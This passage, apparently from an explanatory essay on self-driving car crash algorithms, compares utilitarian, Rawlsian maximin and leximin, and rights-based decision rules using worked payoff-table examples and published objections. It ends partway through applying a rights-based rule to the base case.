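A crash rule that counts only deaths avoids JEREMY's problem with minor harms, but it ignores serious injuries. It would treat a path that paralyses three people as no worse than one that bruises them if the risk of death was the same. Goodall gives a more general formula in which the software multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each path, and picks the path with the lowest total. If severity is the number of deaths, this is the utilitarian rule above. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest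 part technically and the severity scores the hardest part morally.

The severity scores can determine the choice. In Goodall's bridge example, hitting the oncoming bus causes a moderate crash, and squeezing past causes a severe one unless the bus returns to its lane. If the severe crash scores 10 and the moderate one 4, squeezing past is better only if the bus is more than 60 per cent likely to return to its lane. If the moderate crash scores 8 instead, any likelihood above 20 per cent is enough.

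Goodall suggests starting with principles that most people accept, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury. These work well when the outcomes are certain. But almost every crash carries some risk of death, and a strict ranking would justify any number of broken legs to reduce that risk by 0.1 percentage points. The designer therefore needs a weight for each kind of injury. If a broken leg counted as one-hundredth of a death, for example, breaking someone's leg would be justified if it reduced someone's risk of death by more than a percentage point. Goodall proposes the value-of-life estimates used in medicine as a possible starting point for these weights.

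Counting property damage as well as harm to people means putting a price on life. At Leben's figure of $4.1 million per life, a car would raise a child's risk of death by up to 1.2 percentage points to save a $50,000 vehicle. Goodall adds that a car minimising dollar costs would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. A designer can avoid both results by counting only harm to people and using property damage to break ties.

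### The case for adding up

The utilitarian rule gives everyone's survival the same weight, whether they bought the car or are on foot. It also gives an answer for any payoff table, however many paths and people are involved. Anderson and colleagues think software could follow utilitarianism better than people do, since it can do the arithmetic exactly, treat everyone impartially and consider every available action.

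Self-interest may also favour the rule. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash, and Hübner and White (2018) examine their argument in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. Someone equally likely to be any of the five people in the base case has a 79 per cent chance of surviving if the car swerves (3.97 ÷ 5) and a 24 per cent chance if it brakes. The economist John Harsanyi earlier made a similar argument about how a society should distribute resources.

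The argument depends on assuming equal chances. A person who is usually in a car when such crashes happen has less reason to accept the rule. With the base case's figures, braking gives a person better odds if their chance of being the passenger is above about 49 per cent.

Small errors in the survival probabilities rarely matter when the totals are far apart. In the base case, the car would brake only if each pedestrian's chance of surviving a collision were above 0.745, rather than 0.05. Miscounting people is more dangerous. With only one pedestrian, braking scores 1.04 and swerving scores 1.00, so the car brakes. If it mistook a bin for a second pedestrian, the scores would become 1.09 and 1.99, and it would swerve and drive its passenger into the wall.

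The margin is also smaller at realistic speeds. On Rosén and Sander's curve, pedestrians hit at 50 kilometres an hour have a survival probability of about 0.917, so braking gives 4.66 expected survivors when there are four pedestrians. Swerving is better only if the passenger has more than a 70 per cent chance of surviving the crash into the wall. At 30 kilometres an hour, the passenger would need more than a 97 per cent chance, and a small error could change the decision.

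### Who bears the risk

The expected number of survivors does not show how the risk is divided. Suppose one manoeuvre gives each of five people a survival probability of 0.8, for a total of 4.0. Another gives four of them 0.99 and the fifth 0.1, for a total of 4.06. The utilitarian rule chooses the second, although the fifth person gets nothing in return for the added risk. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that theories which let some people's gains offset other people's losses fail to take seriously "the separateness of persons" (discussed in Zhang, 2024, *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*).

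Giving everyone equal weight can also expose some people to more risk than others. Goodall cites crash data showing that, when two drivers collide, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age. A car that used these figures and had to hit one of two otherwise identical vehicles would hit the one carrying a young man. For the same reason, it would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

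Hübner and White object that the rule ignores whether a person was already involved in the danger. It would allow a car to drive into a pedestrian on the pavement, or into a roadside café, to save more people on the road. They compare this to John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which doctors kill a healthy person chosen at random and use the organs to save two or more patients. The lottery would reduce total deaths and improve everyone's chance of survival in advance, but most people find it unacceptable. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether their rule should count pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. Hübner and White reply that an argument based on not knowing one's position gives no reason to exclude bystanders, since anyone might be one.

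The rule also ignores who caused the danger. The Ethics Centre imagines a driver playing "chicken" by driving on the wrong side of the road, straight at a self-driving car. If the reckless driver had two friends on board and the self-driving car had one passenger, the rule could send the self-driving car and its passenger off the road to save the other three.

### Many small harms against one death

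If harms add up, a large enough number of small ones should outweigh a death. Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, imagines that a vast number of people have minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross argues that enough headaches could outweigh a death, though many people think that no number could justify the killing. On this view, a death is less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser harms, each of those harms is less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches.

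Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that a supporting analogy is dubious. A chain of this kind can fail. For instance, if each step down in severity is smaller than the one before, the chain may never reach a harm as mild as a headache.

Norcross's *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) gives another argument, which does not need a long chain. Most people would agree that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. Most would also rather run that risk than have a moderate headache for 24 hours. It seems to follow that one death is better than five million such headaches. The second preference is quite realistic. At the American rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, driving about 84 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of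 a death, and people drive that far for much smaller benefits than avoiding a day's headache. But they choose that risk for themselves, and it is less clear that their preferences could justify imposing a death on someone else.

A payoff table that counts only deaths leaves out headaches but includes small risks of death. Suppose a car must choose between a path that gives one pedestrian a 90 per cent risk of death and a path that adds one percentage point to the risk for each of 100 people on a bus. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so the rule favours the first path. This may seem unfair to the pedestrian, since each person on the bus would face only a slight danger. Utilitarians reply that the second path would probably kill someone on the bus, and that not knowing who doesn't make that death matter less. This is a good reply in the bus case, but it doesn't apply to headaches, because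 they kill nobody.

Zhang points out that a theory which never adds up harms to different people can explain why headaches don't outweigh a life, but has trouble explaining why it is better to save many lives than one. In the base case, the passenger loses 0.98 in survival probability if the car swerves, and each pedestrian loses 0.94 if it brakes. Comparing these losses one at a time always favours the passenger, even with 400 pedestrians. Some philosophers therefore add up harms only when they are similar in seriousness. They must still explain how to treat a tiny risk of a very serious harm, which is what most road users face most of the time.

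### Judging the rule across all traffic

Many of these objections concern a single crash. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, an essay on self-driving cars, proposes looking at vast numbers of tiny risks instead of individual tragedies. A utilitarian can likewise choose the crash rule with the best results across all traffic, even if it sometimes does worse in a particular crash.

This view can answer some of the objections. If cars always gave way to drivers playing chicken, more people would play it, so a rule that refused to reward them might save lives overall. If cars could mount the pavement to reduce deaths, people might be afraid to walk there, and that loss would count too. But these replies depend on how people would behave. Someone who thinks driving into a bystander is wrong in itself will not accept that it is wrong only because it frightens other pedestrians.

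The same view could count against installing the utilitarian rule. Hübner and White cite a warning from Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues that requiring cars to minimise harm could delay their adoption and so lead to more deaths than the rule prevents. Suppose self-driving cars would halve the 39,254 annual road deaths in the United States, and the rule would save one extra life in each of 300 dilemmas a year. If the rule deterred 2 per cent of drivers from switching, and the safety benefit fell in proportion, about 390 more people would die each year from the lower adoption, while the rule would save fewer than 300. A utilitarian would then have to prefer a different crash rule. Judging the rule this way also makes the answer less definite, because the designer has to predict how buyers and other road users will respond.

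Leben suggests comparing rules in simulations with millions of interactions. He predicts that a utilitarian algorithm would produce fewer collisions in total, while a maximin algorithm might produce fewer fatal ones. The utilitarian rule minimises expected deaths in every dilemma, but it can still lead to more fatal collisions because one collision can kill several people. For example, a car might face ten dilemmas in which it can either kill one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of killing four others together. Under the utilitarian rule, it takes the first option each time, causing ten fatal collisions and ten deaths. Under the maximin rule, it takes the second, because everyone then has at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving. On average, this causes five fatal collisions and 20 deaths.

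## The maximin rule, which protects the person worst off

The maximin rule, short for "maximise the minimum", ignores totals and looks only at the person with the lowest survival probability. In the notation of the utilitarian sum, it chooses the manoeuvre with the highest value of:

M(a) = the smallest of s₁(a), s₂(a), …, sₙ(a)

In decision theory, maximin is a cautious strategy in which a person chooses the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls turned it into a principle of justice between people. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) proposed it for cars as an alternative to the utilitarian rule.

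### The original position

Rawls wanted principles that people would accept whatever their place in society. In Leben's account, Rawls imagines people choosing these principles behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides everything that sets one person apart from another, including age, ethnicity, weight, religion, politics and career plans. People still know what humans have in common, such as the need for food and sleep, and general facts about psychology and economics. Rawls called this situation the original position. The people in it are self-interested, but they can't favour themselves because they don't know who they are. In Leben's example, nobody would agree to enslave all Norwegians, since they might turn out to be Norwegian.

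Rawls concluded that people in the original position would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, because any of them might be that person. The maximin rule doesn't require equality. Rawls accepted inequalities of wealth that leave the poorest better off than an equal division would, for example because people work harder when they can earn more. Similarly, a car following maximin would take a path that gives two people survival probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 over one that gives both of them 0.5.

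People behind the veil also need a measure of how well off someone is that doesn't depend on personal taste. Rawls used "primary goods", which people need whatever else they want from life. Leben lists life, health, opportunity and essential resources as primary goods, but counts only health in a crash. He argues that this avoids the difficulty utilitarians face in comparing one person's happiness with another's.

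Leben adds that the rule should compare what people gain or lose, not just where they end up. Suppose a self-driving ambulance carries a patient with a 0.5 chance of surviving an illness. One path would lower that chance to 0.4 and leave a pedestrian unharmed. Another would leave the patient at 0.5 but lower the pedestrian's chance from 0.99 to 0.6. The second path is better if we compare final chances of survival, because the lowest is 0.5 instead of 0.4. But the first is better if we compare losses, because the patient loses only 0.1, while the pedestrian would lose 0.39 on the second path. The two methods agree in most crashes because, before the danger arose, nearly everyone on the road was almost certain to survive the next minute.

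### The procedure

The software follows four steps:

1. Find the lowest survival probability in each row of the payoff table.
2. Choose the manoeuvre with the highest of these minimums.
3. If manoeuvres tie, mask the tied values (that is, ignore them) and repeat steps 1 and 2 with the values that remain.
4. If no values remain, choose one of the tied manoeuvres at random.

In the base case, the lowest survival chance is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so the car brakes. This results in about 3.8 expected deaths, compared with about 1.0 under the utilitarian rule. Adding more pedestrians with the same survival chances would not change the choice.

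Many people find this hard to accept. Philosophical Disquisitions reports two replies from Leben. The first is that the result seems less strange to someone who imagines not knowing which of the five people they would be. The second is that every moral rule gives counterintuitive results somewhere if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply is probably true, but it applies equally to the utilitarian rule and so gives no reason to prefer maximin. The first depends on what people behind the veil know, which Rawls and Harsanyi long disputed.

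The maximin rule also uses harm values. It scores each path by the highest harm value of anyone on it, and the car takes the path with the lowest score. The path that hits a cyclist, which scored 0.9 under the utilitarian rule, scores 0.8 under maximin because only the cyclist's harm value counts.

### Small errors and large consequences

Swapping the 0.05 and the 0.01 in the base case doesn't change the utilitarian rule's choice, but it makes the maximin car swerve, so the expected number of deaths is 0.99 instead of 3.81. A change of four percentage points in each of two estimates therefore determines whether one person or four people will probably die.

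Errors of this size are realistic. Suppose each pedestrian would have a 0.92 probability of surviving if the car braked, as on Rosén and Sander's curve at about 50 kilometres an hour, and the passenger would have a 0.90 probability if it swerved. Maximin then favours braking. But if the estimate for each side has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the software will rank the two options the wrong way round about one time in three.

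By maximin's own standard, this mistake is minor, because the worst-off person's survival probability is only 0.02 lower than it could have been. Small errors near the utilitarian rule's tipping point can also make it choose the wrong option, but the two options' expected deaths are nearly equal there, so the mistake adds few expected deaths. Near maximin's tipping point, the totals can differ greatly. In this example, braking causes 0.33 expected deaths and swerving 0.14, so the software would save lives on average by misapplying maximin. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person can accept this, but anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters at all should see a serious defect in letting measurement error decide between such different totals.

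Errors also bias maximin, because the lowest of several uncertain estimates is usually too low: the software picks out whichever person's chances it has underestimated most. If it estimates the four pedestrians' chances separately, each with an independent error of 0.03, the lowest estimate will average about 0.89, although each pedestrian's true figure is 0.92. That average is below the passenger's 0.90, and the software would choose wrongly about 60 per cent of the time. The effect grows with the size of the group, so a rule that is supposed to disregard how many people are in each group would tend to favour the larger one. The effect would be smaller in practice, because the estimates share some errors, such as a wrong impact speed. A designer could correct for it, but only by knowing how large the errors are and how far they are shared.

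### Ties and the change to leximin

The four steps leave open what to mask when several people share the lowest value. In his book, Leben gives an example with two manoeuvres and three people. The payoffs are (3, −8, −8) for the first manoeuvre and (−8, 2, 8) for the second. They are changes in primary goods, not probabilities, so they can be negative. Both minimums are −8, and the choice depends on how the software breaks the tie:

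- **Mask every −8.** This leaves 3 for the first manoeuvre, and 2 and 8 for the second. The new minimums are 3 and 2, so the first manoeuvre wins.
- **Mask one −8 in each.** This leaves 3 and −8 for the first manoeuvre, and 2 and 8 for the second. The new minimums are −8 and 2, so the second manoeuvre wins.

In his paper, Leben masked every tied value, a procedure he calls Maximin+. In his book, he masks one tied value at a time, which gives leximin. He still believes that Rawls would have chosen Maximin+, but he came to prefer leximin after considering cases with more than two people. If one manoeuvre gives three people (1, 2, 2) and another gives them (1, 1, 2), the first is better for the second person and no worse for anyone else, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Maximin+ masks all the 1s, leaving a lowest value of 2 on both sides, then masks the 2s and chooses at random. Leximin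 masks a single 1 on each side, compares 2 with 1 and picks the first manoeuvre.

Leben proves that leximin never makes this kind of mistake. Suppose manoeuvre A is at least as good as B for everyone and better for someone. When each manoeuvre's payoffs are listed from lowest to highest, A's lowest payoff can't be below B's lowest, A's second-lowest can't be below B's second-lowest, and so on. At least one of A's payoffs must also be higher than the payoff in the same position on B's list. Leximin compares the two lists from the lowest payoff up and chooses by the first difference, which must favour A.

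The change matters most when one person's life is at stake against several others'. In Leben's trolley case, five people lose 99 units each if the car does nothing, and one person loses 99 if it intervenes. Maximin+ masks every −99, which leaves only zeros, so it chooses at random. Leximin masks one −99 on each side. That leaves four people losing 99 if the car does nothing and nobody losing anything if it intervenes, so Leximin saves the five.

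Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that economists such as Amartya Sen and Peter Hammond were already using leximin in 1976, before Leben's work. Leben had thought that moving on to the next-lowest payoff might be his one original contribution to the moral theory.

Exact ties will be rare on the road, because survival estimates can differ in the third decimal place. If one person would have a survival probability of 0.049 on one path, and five people would each have 0.050 on another, leximin saves the one. It saves the five only if the figures match exactly. Treating close values as tied, say those within 0.05 of each other, would avoid this, but it can make the rule go round in circles. Suppose two people are at risk and the car has three options:

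| Manoeuvre | Worst-off person | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Steer left | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Steer right | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Braking and steering left tie on the worst-off person, and braking is better for the other person, so braking beats steering left. Steering left beats steering right for the same reason. But 0.58 and 0.50 are too far apart to count as a tie, so steering right beats braking, which leaves the software with no best option.

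The car could avoid the circle by shortlisting every manoeuvre whose minimum is within 0.05 of the highest, then comparing how the other person would fare under each. That rules out braking and selects steering left. However, if something blocked the path to the right, the highest minimum would be 0.54, braking would make the shortlist, and the car would brake. Its choice between braking and steering left would therefore depend on whether it could steer right, even though it would not steer right in either case.

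### Rawls, Harsanyi and the thickness of the veil

Harsanyi accepted the original position but thought it led to a different rule. In standard decision theory, a self-interested person facing a gamble multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. Leben illustrates this with a dice game that costs $10 to play and pays $120 if the die lands on 4. The expected payout is $120 ÷ 6 = $20, so the game is worth playing. Harsanyi applied the same reasoning to a person behind the veil. Because that person has an equal chance of being anyone, they would choose the option with the highest average payoff, which is also the highest total if the number of people is fixed.

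Leben turns the dice game into a choice for society, which he calls Reverse Russian Roulette. Six people can each receive 10 units, or one can receive 120 while the other five get nothing. Harsanyi's rule picks the unequal division because its expected payoff is 20 rather than 10, while Rawls's picks the equal one because the person worst off gets 10 rather than nothing.

The equal division probably appeals to many people, but that may be because each extra unit adds less wellbeing. If 10 units of food keep someone alive, 120 are not 12 times as valuable, so a person who maximised expected wellbeing could reject the gamble without using maximin. Increases in the probability of survival don't lose value in this way. For a group of people facing the same risk, raising each person's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 prevents as many deaths as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. Without this ordinary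 reason for caution, maximin needs a stronger defence in a crash than it does for dividing income.

Leben defends the rule by arguing that people behind the veil don't know how many people hold each position. They know that the unequal division leaves someone with nothing, but this could be five people or five million. Without the numbers they can't calculate an expected payoff, so they choose the safer division. Leben calls this a "thick" veil and attributes it to Rawls. He grants that Harsanyi is right if the veil is "thin", meaning people know the numbers but not which person they are.

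Leben's main reason for the thick veil is that it makes everyone's interests identical. If people know that one person in 50 is paralysed, they can tell themselves that they have only a 2 per cent chance of being that person. Leben thinks they should not know the chance, so that they take the paralysed person's interests fully into account. But a thin veil already makes everyone's interests identical. Everyone behind it faces the same 2 per cent chance, so nobody can bend the rules in their own favour. The thick veil gives the paralysed person more weight, which may be good, but impartiality does not require it.

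Not knowing the numbers doesn't mean people should use maximin. Suppose one path gives everyone a survival probability of 0.06. On another path, some people have 0.05 and the rest have 0.99, in unknown proportions. Maximin requires the first path. But a self-interested person who took the second would lose at most 0.01 and might gain 0.93, so not knowing the odds seems a poor reason to refuse it. Expected value theory gives no answer without probabilities, although Leben writes that it predicts maximin when the numbers are hidden. Maximin is one of several rules that people could use in that case.

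The thick veil also fits badly with leximin. Behind it, (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) look the same, since in both cases someone gets 1 and someone gets 2. To tell them apart, a person has to know how many people get each amount. Leben partly concedes this when he writes that Harsanyi was right that numbers can matter in weighing equal losses. He argues in a note that, for someone who might be anybody, it matters whether two people are better off or only one, and that this is different from calculating a probability. That may be so, but the comparison still depends on information that the thick veil was supposed to hide. If people can use the count to break a tie, they need a further reason to ignore it in every other case.

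Leben regards the veil as a tool for producing cooperation. He prefers leximin mainly because, he claims, it always produces cooperation, while the utilitarian rule sometimes fails to.

### Keeling's objections

Keeling argues that there is reason to reject Leben's algorithm, partly because its original version would choose at random between killing one person and killing several if all of them had the same survival probability. Keeling notes that leximin with complete information would save the greater number. The random choice comes from hiding how many people are on each side. Leben had commented on a draft of Keeling's chapter, and the version of leximin in his book saves the greater number in these cases. But in the chapters that set out the rule, Leben doesn't mention Keeling, and he justifies the change by the failure of Maximin+ to pick Pareto improvements. The change answers the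 objection only for exact ties, because leximin still lets the larger group die when the one person's chances are slightly worse than everyone else's.

Another objection, which Keeling credits to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is that the rule distributes probabilities of survival, and it isn't obvious that these are primary goods, even though survival itself is. The people in Leben's original position choose between gambles on a primary good, whereas the people in Rawls's divide up the goods themselves.

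Suppose a car can expose one pedestrian to a 2 per cent risk of death or 100 people to a 1 per cent risk each, with everyone else safe. Under maximin, the car compares the worst-off person's chance of survival on each path, 98 per cent against 99 per cent, and exposes the 100. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on the other path. Leximin gives the same result, because the worst-off people on the two paths are not tied.

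Leben could reply that a lower chance of living is a real loss to a person at the time, and that chances are all the car can base its choice on. He could not easily apply maximin to the outcomes themselves, because somebody might die on every path in a dilemma. The worst possible outcome would then nearly always be the same, and the rule would rarely favour one path over another.

Keeling also argues from the Archimedean property, an assumption in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Under this assumption, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer a gamble between A and C to the certainty of B, if the chance of C is small enough. Most people's behaviour fits this. Leben himself mentions that three billion people took commercial flights in one year and 210 died, a risk of about 7 in 100 million, and that most travellers willingly accept such a risk.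 A traveller who applied maximin to their own life would compare dying in a plane crash with missing the trip, and stay at home.

Maximin conflicts with the Archimedean property because it gives the worst position full weight, however unlikely a person is to occupy it. Suppose one policy gives each of 1,000 people a survival probability of 0.90. Another gives 999 of them 0.99 and the last person 0.89. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 would have good reason to choose the second, which reduces the expected deaths from 100 to about 10. Maximin favors the first because its lowest survival probability is higher. Leximin does too, since it considers people who are better off only when the worst-off are tied.

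The thick veil may answer this objection, because people who don't know that 999 others are in the better position can't tell how small the chance of the worst one is. The strength of the objection therefore depends on who is right in the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Leben's theory also allows people to consent to risks, which is how he deals with smokers and air travellers. But he acknowledges that a car will almost certainly never have time to ask the people in front of it.

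### One crash at a time

Rawls used his principles to judge political and economic institutions, which shape a person's prospects over a whole life. Leben applies maximin to individual decisions, and this can produce results that a Rawlsian should find troubling. Suppose Ann and Bob are involved in two dilemmas together. In the first, the car can give each of them a survival probability of 0.90, or give Ann 1.00 and Bob 0.85. In the second, it can again give each of them 0.90, or give Ann 0.85 and Bob 1.00.

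Maximin picks the equal option each time, so each person's chance of surviving both dilemmas is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Picking the unequal option each time would have given each of them a 0.85 chance, so protecting the worst-off person in each crash leaves both people worse off. Leximin's guarantee about Pareto improvements therefore holds for a single decision but not for a series.

Two people are unlikely to meet in this way twice, but the same thing can happen across a population. If road users are as likely to be in Ann's place as in Bob's, the unequal option gives them an average survival probability of 0.925 in each dilemma, compared with 0.90 for the equal option. Under Leben's method for longer sequences, the software takes the minimum at each stage and applies leximin to the resulting list. It still picks the equal option here, because it compares (0.90, 0.90) with (0.85, 0.85).

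A Rawlsian could instead use maximin to choose the policy that all cars follow. They would choose the crash rule that gives the best lifetime prospects to the people most at risk on the roads, and that rule might not apply maximin in every crash.

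## Rights-based rules, which forbid certain harms

The utilitarian and maximin rules assess a manoeuvre only by the survival probabilities in its row of the payoff table. A rights-based rule also takes into account how a harm comes about and whether the person harmed agreed to the risk.

### Natural rights and the duty not to harm

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people have rights that no government gave them, and that nobody may harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Robert Nozick developed a modern version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). For Nozick, rights are limits on what anyone may do, not goods to maximise, so it is wrong to violate one person's rights even if doing so would prevent five similar violations. Leben pictures a right as a boundary around a person, their actions and their property, which others may cross only with that person's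 consent.

The theory depends on the difference between negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, and positive duties, such as the duty to rescue. Natural rights theorists are known for denying that people have any positive duties. On their view, a passer-by who lets a child drown to keep their new shoes dry violates nobody's rights, but anyone who forced the passer-by to give up the shoes would violate the passer-by's rights.

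Many people who find this too harsh still think that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. Hübner and White explain this with two of Foot's examples. A doctor may withhold a scarce drug from one patient who needs all of it if the same dose would save five others, but may not kill a patient and use the organs to save five. In both cases one person dies and five live, but withholding the drug only denies someone help, while taking the organs means killing.

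### A filter followed by a choice

Leben knew of no algorithm based on natural rights, so he sketched one. The software would identify actions that violate someone's rights to life, health, liberty or property, and would never take them without explicit consent. It would permit everything else. Because the theory contains no positive duties, its solution to every dilemma is to do nothing.

A programmer would need more detail than this. One way to fill in the sketch is to measure how much each manoeuvre worsens each person's chances, compared with a default manoeuvre d that counts as doing nothing:

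1. Choose the default manoeuvre d.
2. For every other manoeuvre a, calculate the risk it imposes on each person i, which is rᵢ(a) = sᵢ(d) − sᵢ(a).
3. Remove a if rᵢ(a) is above a threshold t for anyone who has not consented.
4. Choose among the manoeuvres that remain.

The default always passes the filter because it adds no risk compared with itself. A designer could instead cap each person's total risk, but then every manoeuvre might fail, because in a dilemma they all put someone at serious risk. The fourth step also needs its own rule. If two manoeuvres pass and one would save more people, a theory with no duty to help gives no reason to prefer it. The designer could use the utilitarian rule or leximin for this step.

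*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) proposes a related approach based on Immanuel Kant's theory of rights. It offers a logical framework, not software that could drive a car. Kant separated duties of right, which the law may enforce, from ethical duties, which nobody can be forced to fulfil for the right reasons. The paper argues that self-driving cars should follow only duties of right. On this view, nobody may push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people, because the duty not to kill him is enforceable and the duty to rescue the five is only ethical.

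The harder problem is a conflict between two enforceable duties. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* gives the example of a town that requires drivers to stop at stop signs, forbids them to stop outside military bases, and then puts a stop sign outside a base. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligations, can't represent this situation, because one of its theorems is that nobody can be obliged both to do something and not to do it. The paper favours a logic in which lawmakers explicitly revise the rules until they no longer conflict. This could help engineers find contradictions before a car is on the road, but it wouldn't determine which duty should take priority.

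### What counts as doing nothing

Someone standing beside a trolley track can do nothing by leaving the switch alone, but it is less clear what doing nothing means for a moving car. In the earlier example, where a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, holding speed instead of braking in the lane would raise the pedestrian's risk of death from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. Leaving the controls alone in this way would usually protect nobody's rights.

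Braking in lane is a more sensible default, but it isn't neutral. Hard braking can endanger a motorcyclist close behind. Staying in lane around a bend requires steering, and a car that is changing lanes has no single lane to stay in. Suppose a car has begun to pull out around a parked van when a cyclist appears in the new lane and a child steps into the old one. The car hits the cyclist if the default is to continue on its current path, and the child if the default is to return to its original lane. Engineers would have to decide in advance which of these counts as "doing nothing".

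Following a default may count as doing harm even when the default is clear. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, illustrates the usual distinction between doing and allowing harm with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. Bob is not permitted to push a boulder out of his way if it would crush Victor on the slope below. But if the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, Bob may drive on without using his car to block it. He does harm in the first case and only allows it in the second, although each man stands to lose the same in both.

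Ordinary drivers are different from Bob in the second case. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too scared or distracted to swerve, Woollard argues that the driver does harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. It seems strange to say that the driver merely allowed the collision. Woollard also imagines a self-driving car taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The delay will kill the passenger if the car stops, but it will run over the pedestrian if it carries on. Having been instructed to do nothing would not be a good excuse for running over the pedestrian.

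Woollard argues that constraints against doing harm can still apply to self-driving cars, even though nobody controls one quite as a driver controls an ordinary car, and some philosophers think the car is too much like a natural object to be an agent. Society may need conventions to settle whether the owner, the manufacturer or the car itself counts as doing what the car does. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* says similar care is needed over whether a harm is intended or a side effect, and over who is responsible for the situation.

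If hitting the pedestrians counts as doing harm, both manoeuvres in the base case violate a negative duty. Foot took this view of the driver of the runaway trolley, and concluded that the driver should kill one person instead of five. By the same reasoning, the car should swerve, as it would under the utilitarian rule. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* finds this reasoning incomplete, because it is unclear why justice would forbid violating one person's rights to save five lives but allow it to avoid violating five people's rights. Nozick's theory leads to the same objection, since it doesn't permit committing one violation to avoid several. But a designer who accepts the objection still has to decide what the car does.

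### How likely a harm must be

Every journey puts other people at some small risk of death. If any risk without consent violated a right, nobody could drive.

Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. A simple cut-off is awkward for natural rights theorists. They hold that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights, so they would have to explain why imposing a tiny chance of a great harm does not. Nozick considered allowing some risky activities on condition that people compensate those they put at risk. Compulsory car insurance works somewhat like this, but no payment can compensate a person who has died.

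In the software, the cut-off is the threshold t, and its value can determine what the car does. The base case hides this because its numbers are so extreme. Here is a milder version, again with one passenger and four pedestrians:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.321 |
| Swerve into wall | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.024 |

With braking as the default, swerving imposes a risk of 0.019 on the passenger. A threshold of 0.02 allows the car to swerve, while a threshold of 0.01 requires it to brake, which causes about 13 times as many expected deaths as swerving. Natural rights theory gives no reason to prefer one threshold to the other, and the estimate of the passenger's risk could easily be wrong by more than the difference between the two thresholds.

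A threshold for each person also does not limit the total harm. If the threshold t is 0.01, the car may impose a 0.009 risk of death on each of 200 people, even though this would kill 1.8 of them on average. A limit on the total would prevent this, but it would require adding up risks to different people, which rights-based rules are supposed to avoid.

Replanning creates a similar gap. The software updates the car's path several times a second, and each new path could become the default for the next comparison. Ten steering changes could each add 0.009 to the same pedestrian's risk and pass the filter, even though together they add 0.09. The designer could prevent this by measuring every change from the path the car was on when the emergency began, but the software would then need a definition of when an emergency begins.

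### Consent and right of way

In the base case, the passenger's consent could reverse the decision. Swerving fails the filter because it imposes a risk of 0.98 on the passenger. If the passenger had agreed to that risk, swerving would pass, and a final step based on expected survivors would select it. This consent might come from accepting a taxi company's terms of service, in which case a clause in those terms could determine whether the four pedestrians live.

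Most passengers accept the ordinary risks of a car journey, but that is different from agreeing that the car may drive them into a wall. Someone who taps "accept" without reading the terms has hardly given the explicit consent that Leben's sketch requires, and a young child can't give it. Pedestrians have agreed to even less. Most people have no other way to get to work or to the shops, which weakens the claim that everyone who uses the roads accepts their dangers.

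Consent can also be a matter of degree. Hübner and White discuss an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which five railway workmen are on one track and a picnicker is on another. The workmen know about the danger and receive extra pay for it. The mayor invited the picnicker and promised that the track was safe. Thomson thinks if the mayor had to direct a runaway trolley, the mayor should let it hit the workmen, because the picnicker has the stronger claim. A passenger who knowingly accepted a cheaper fare in a car that might sacrifice them would be in a position like the workmen's.

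Right of way is easier for software to determine, since it depends on signals, markings and positions. But traffic rules set out who should wait, and someone who breaks them doesn't necessarily have a weaker claim to life. A child chasing a ball may break the same rule as an adult who runs across the road for a dare. The car would have to judge how much each was to blame, which its sensors can't measure.

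Even when it is clear who is at fault, it may not be clear whom the car should hit. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* describes a car that can avoid five people illegally crossing an American interstate highway only by swerving into a motorcyclist in the next lane. The paper predicts that manufacturers would program the car to hit the motorcyclist in a state where they must pay for deaths regardless of fault, since one death costs less than five. In a state where the victims' own negligence bars any claim, it predicts that the car would hit the five. According to the paper, either law would be legitimate.

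This prediction shows how a legal rule could shape the software, but it accounts poorly for the motorcyclist's rights. In the first state, the motorcyclist dies because one death is cheaper than five, although they were riding legally and had agreed to nothing. Fault seems more relevant when someone deliberately creates the danger, like the driver playing chicken on the wrong side of the road. Under a rule that gave such drivers a weaker claim, the car would not take an innocent passenger off the road to save them, as it could under the utilitarian rule.

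### Two versions applied to the base case

In the first version, braking in lane is the default. Swerving would lower the passenger's survival probability from 0.99 to 0.01, so the filter removes that option and the car brakes. The car would also brake if there were 40 pedestrians, because the filter depends only on how swerving affects the passenger.

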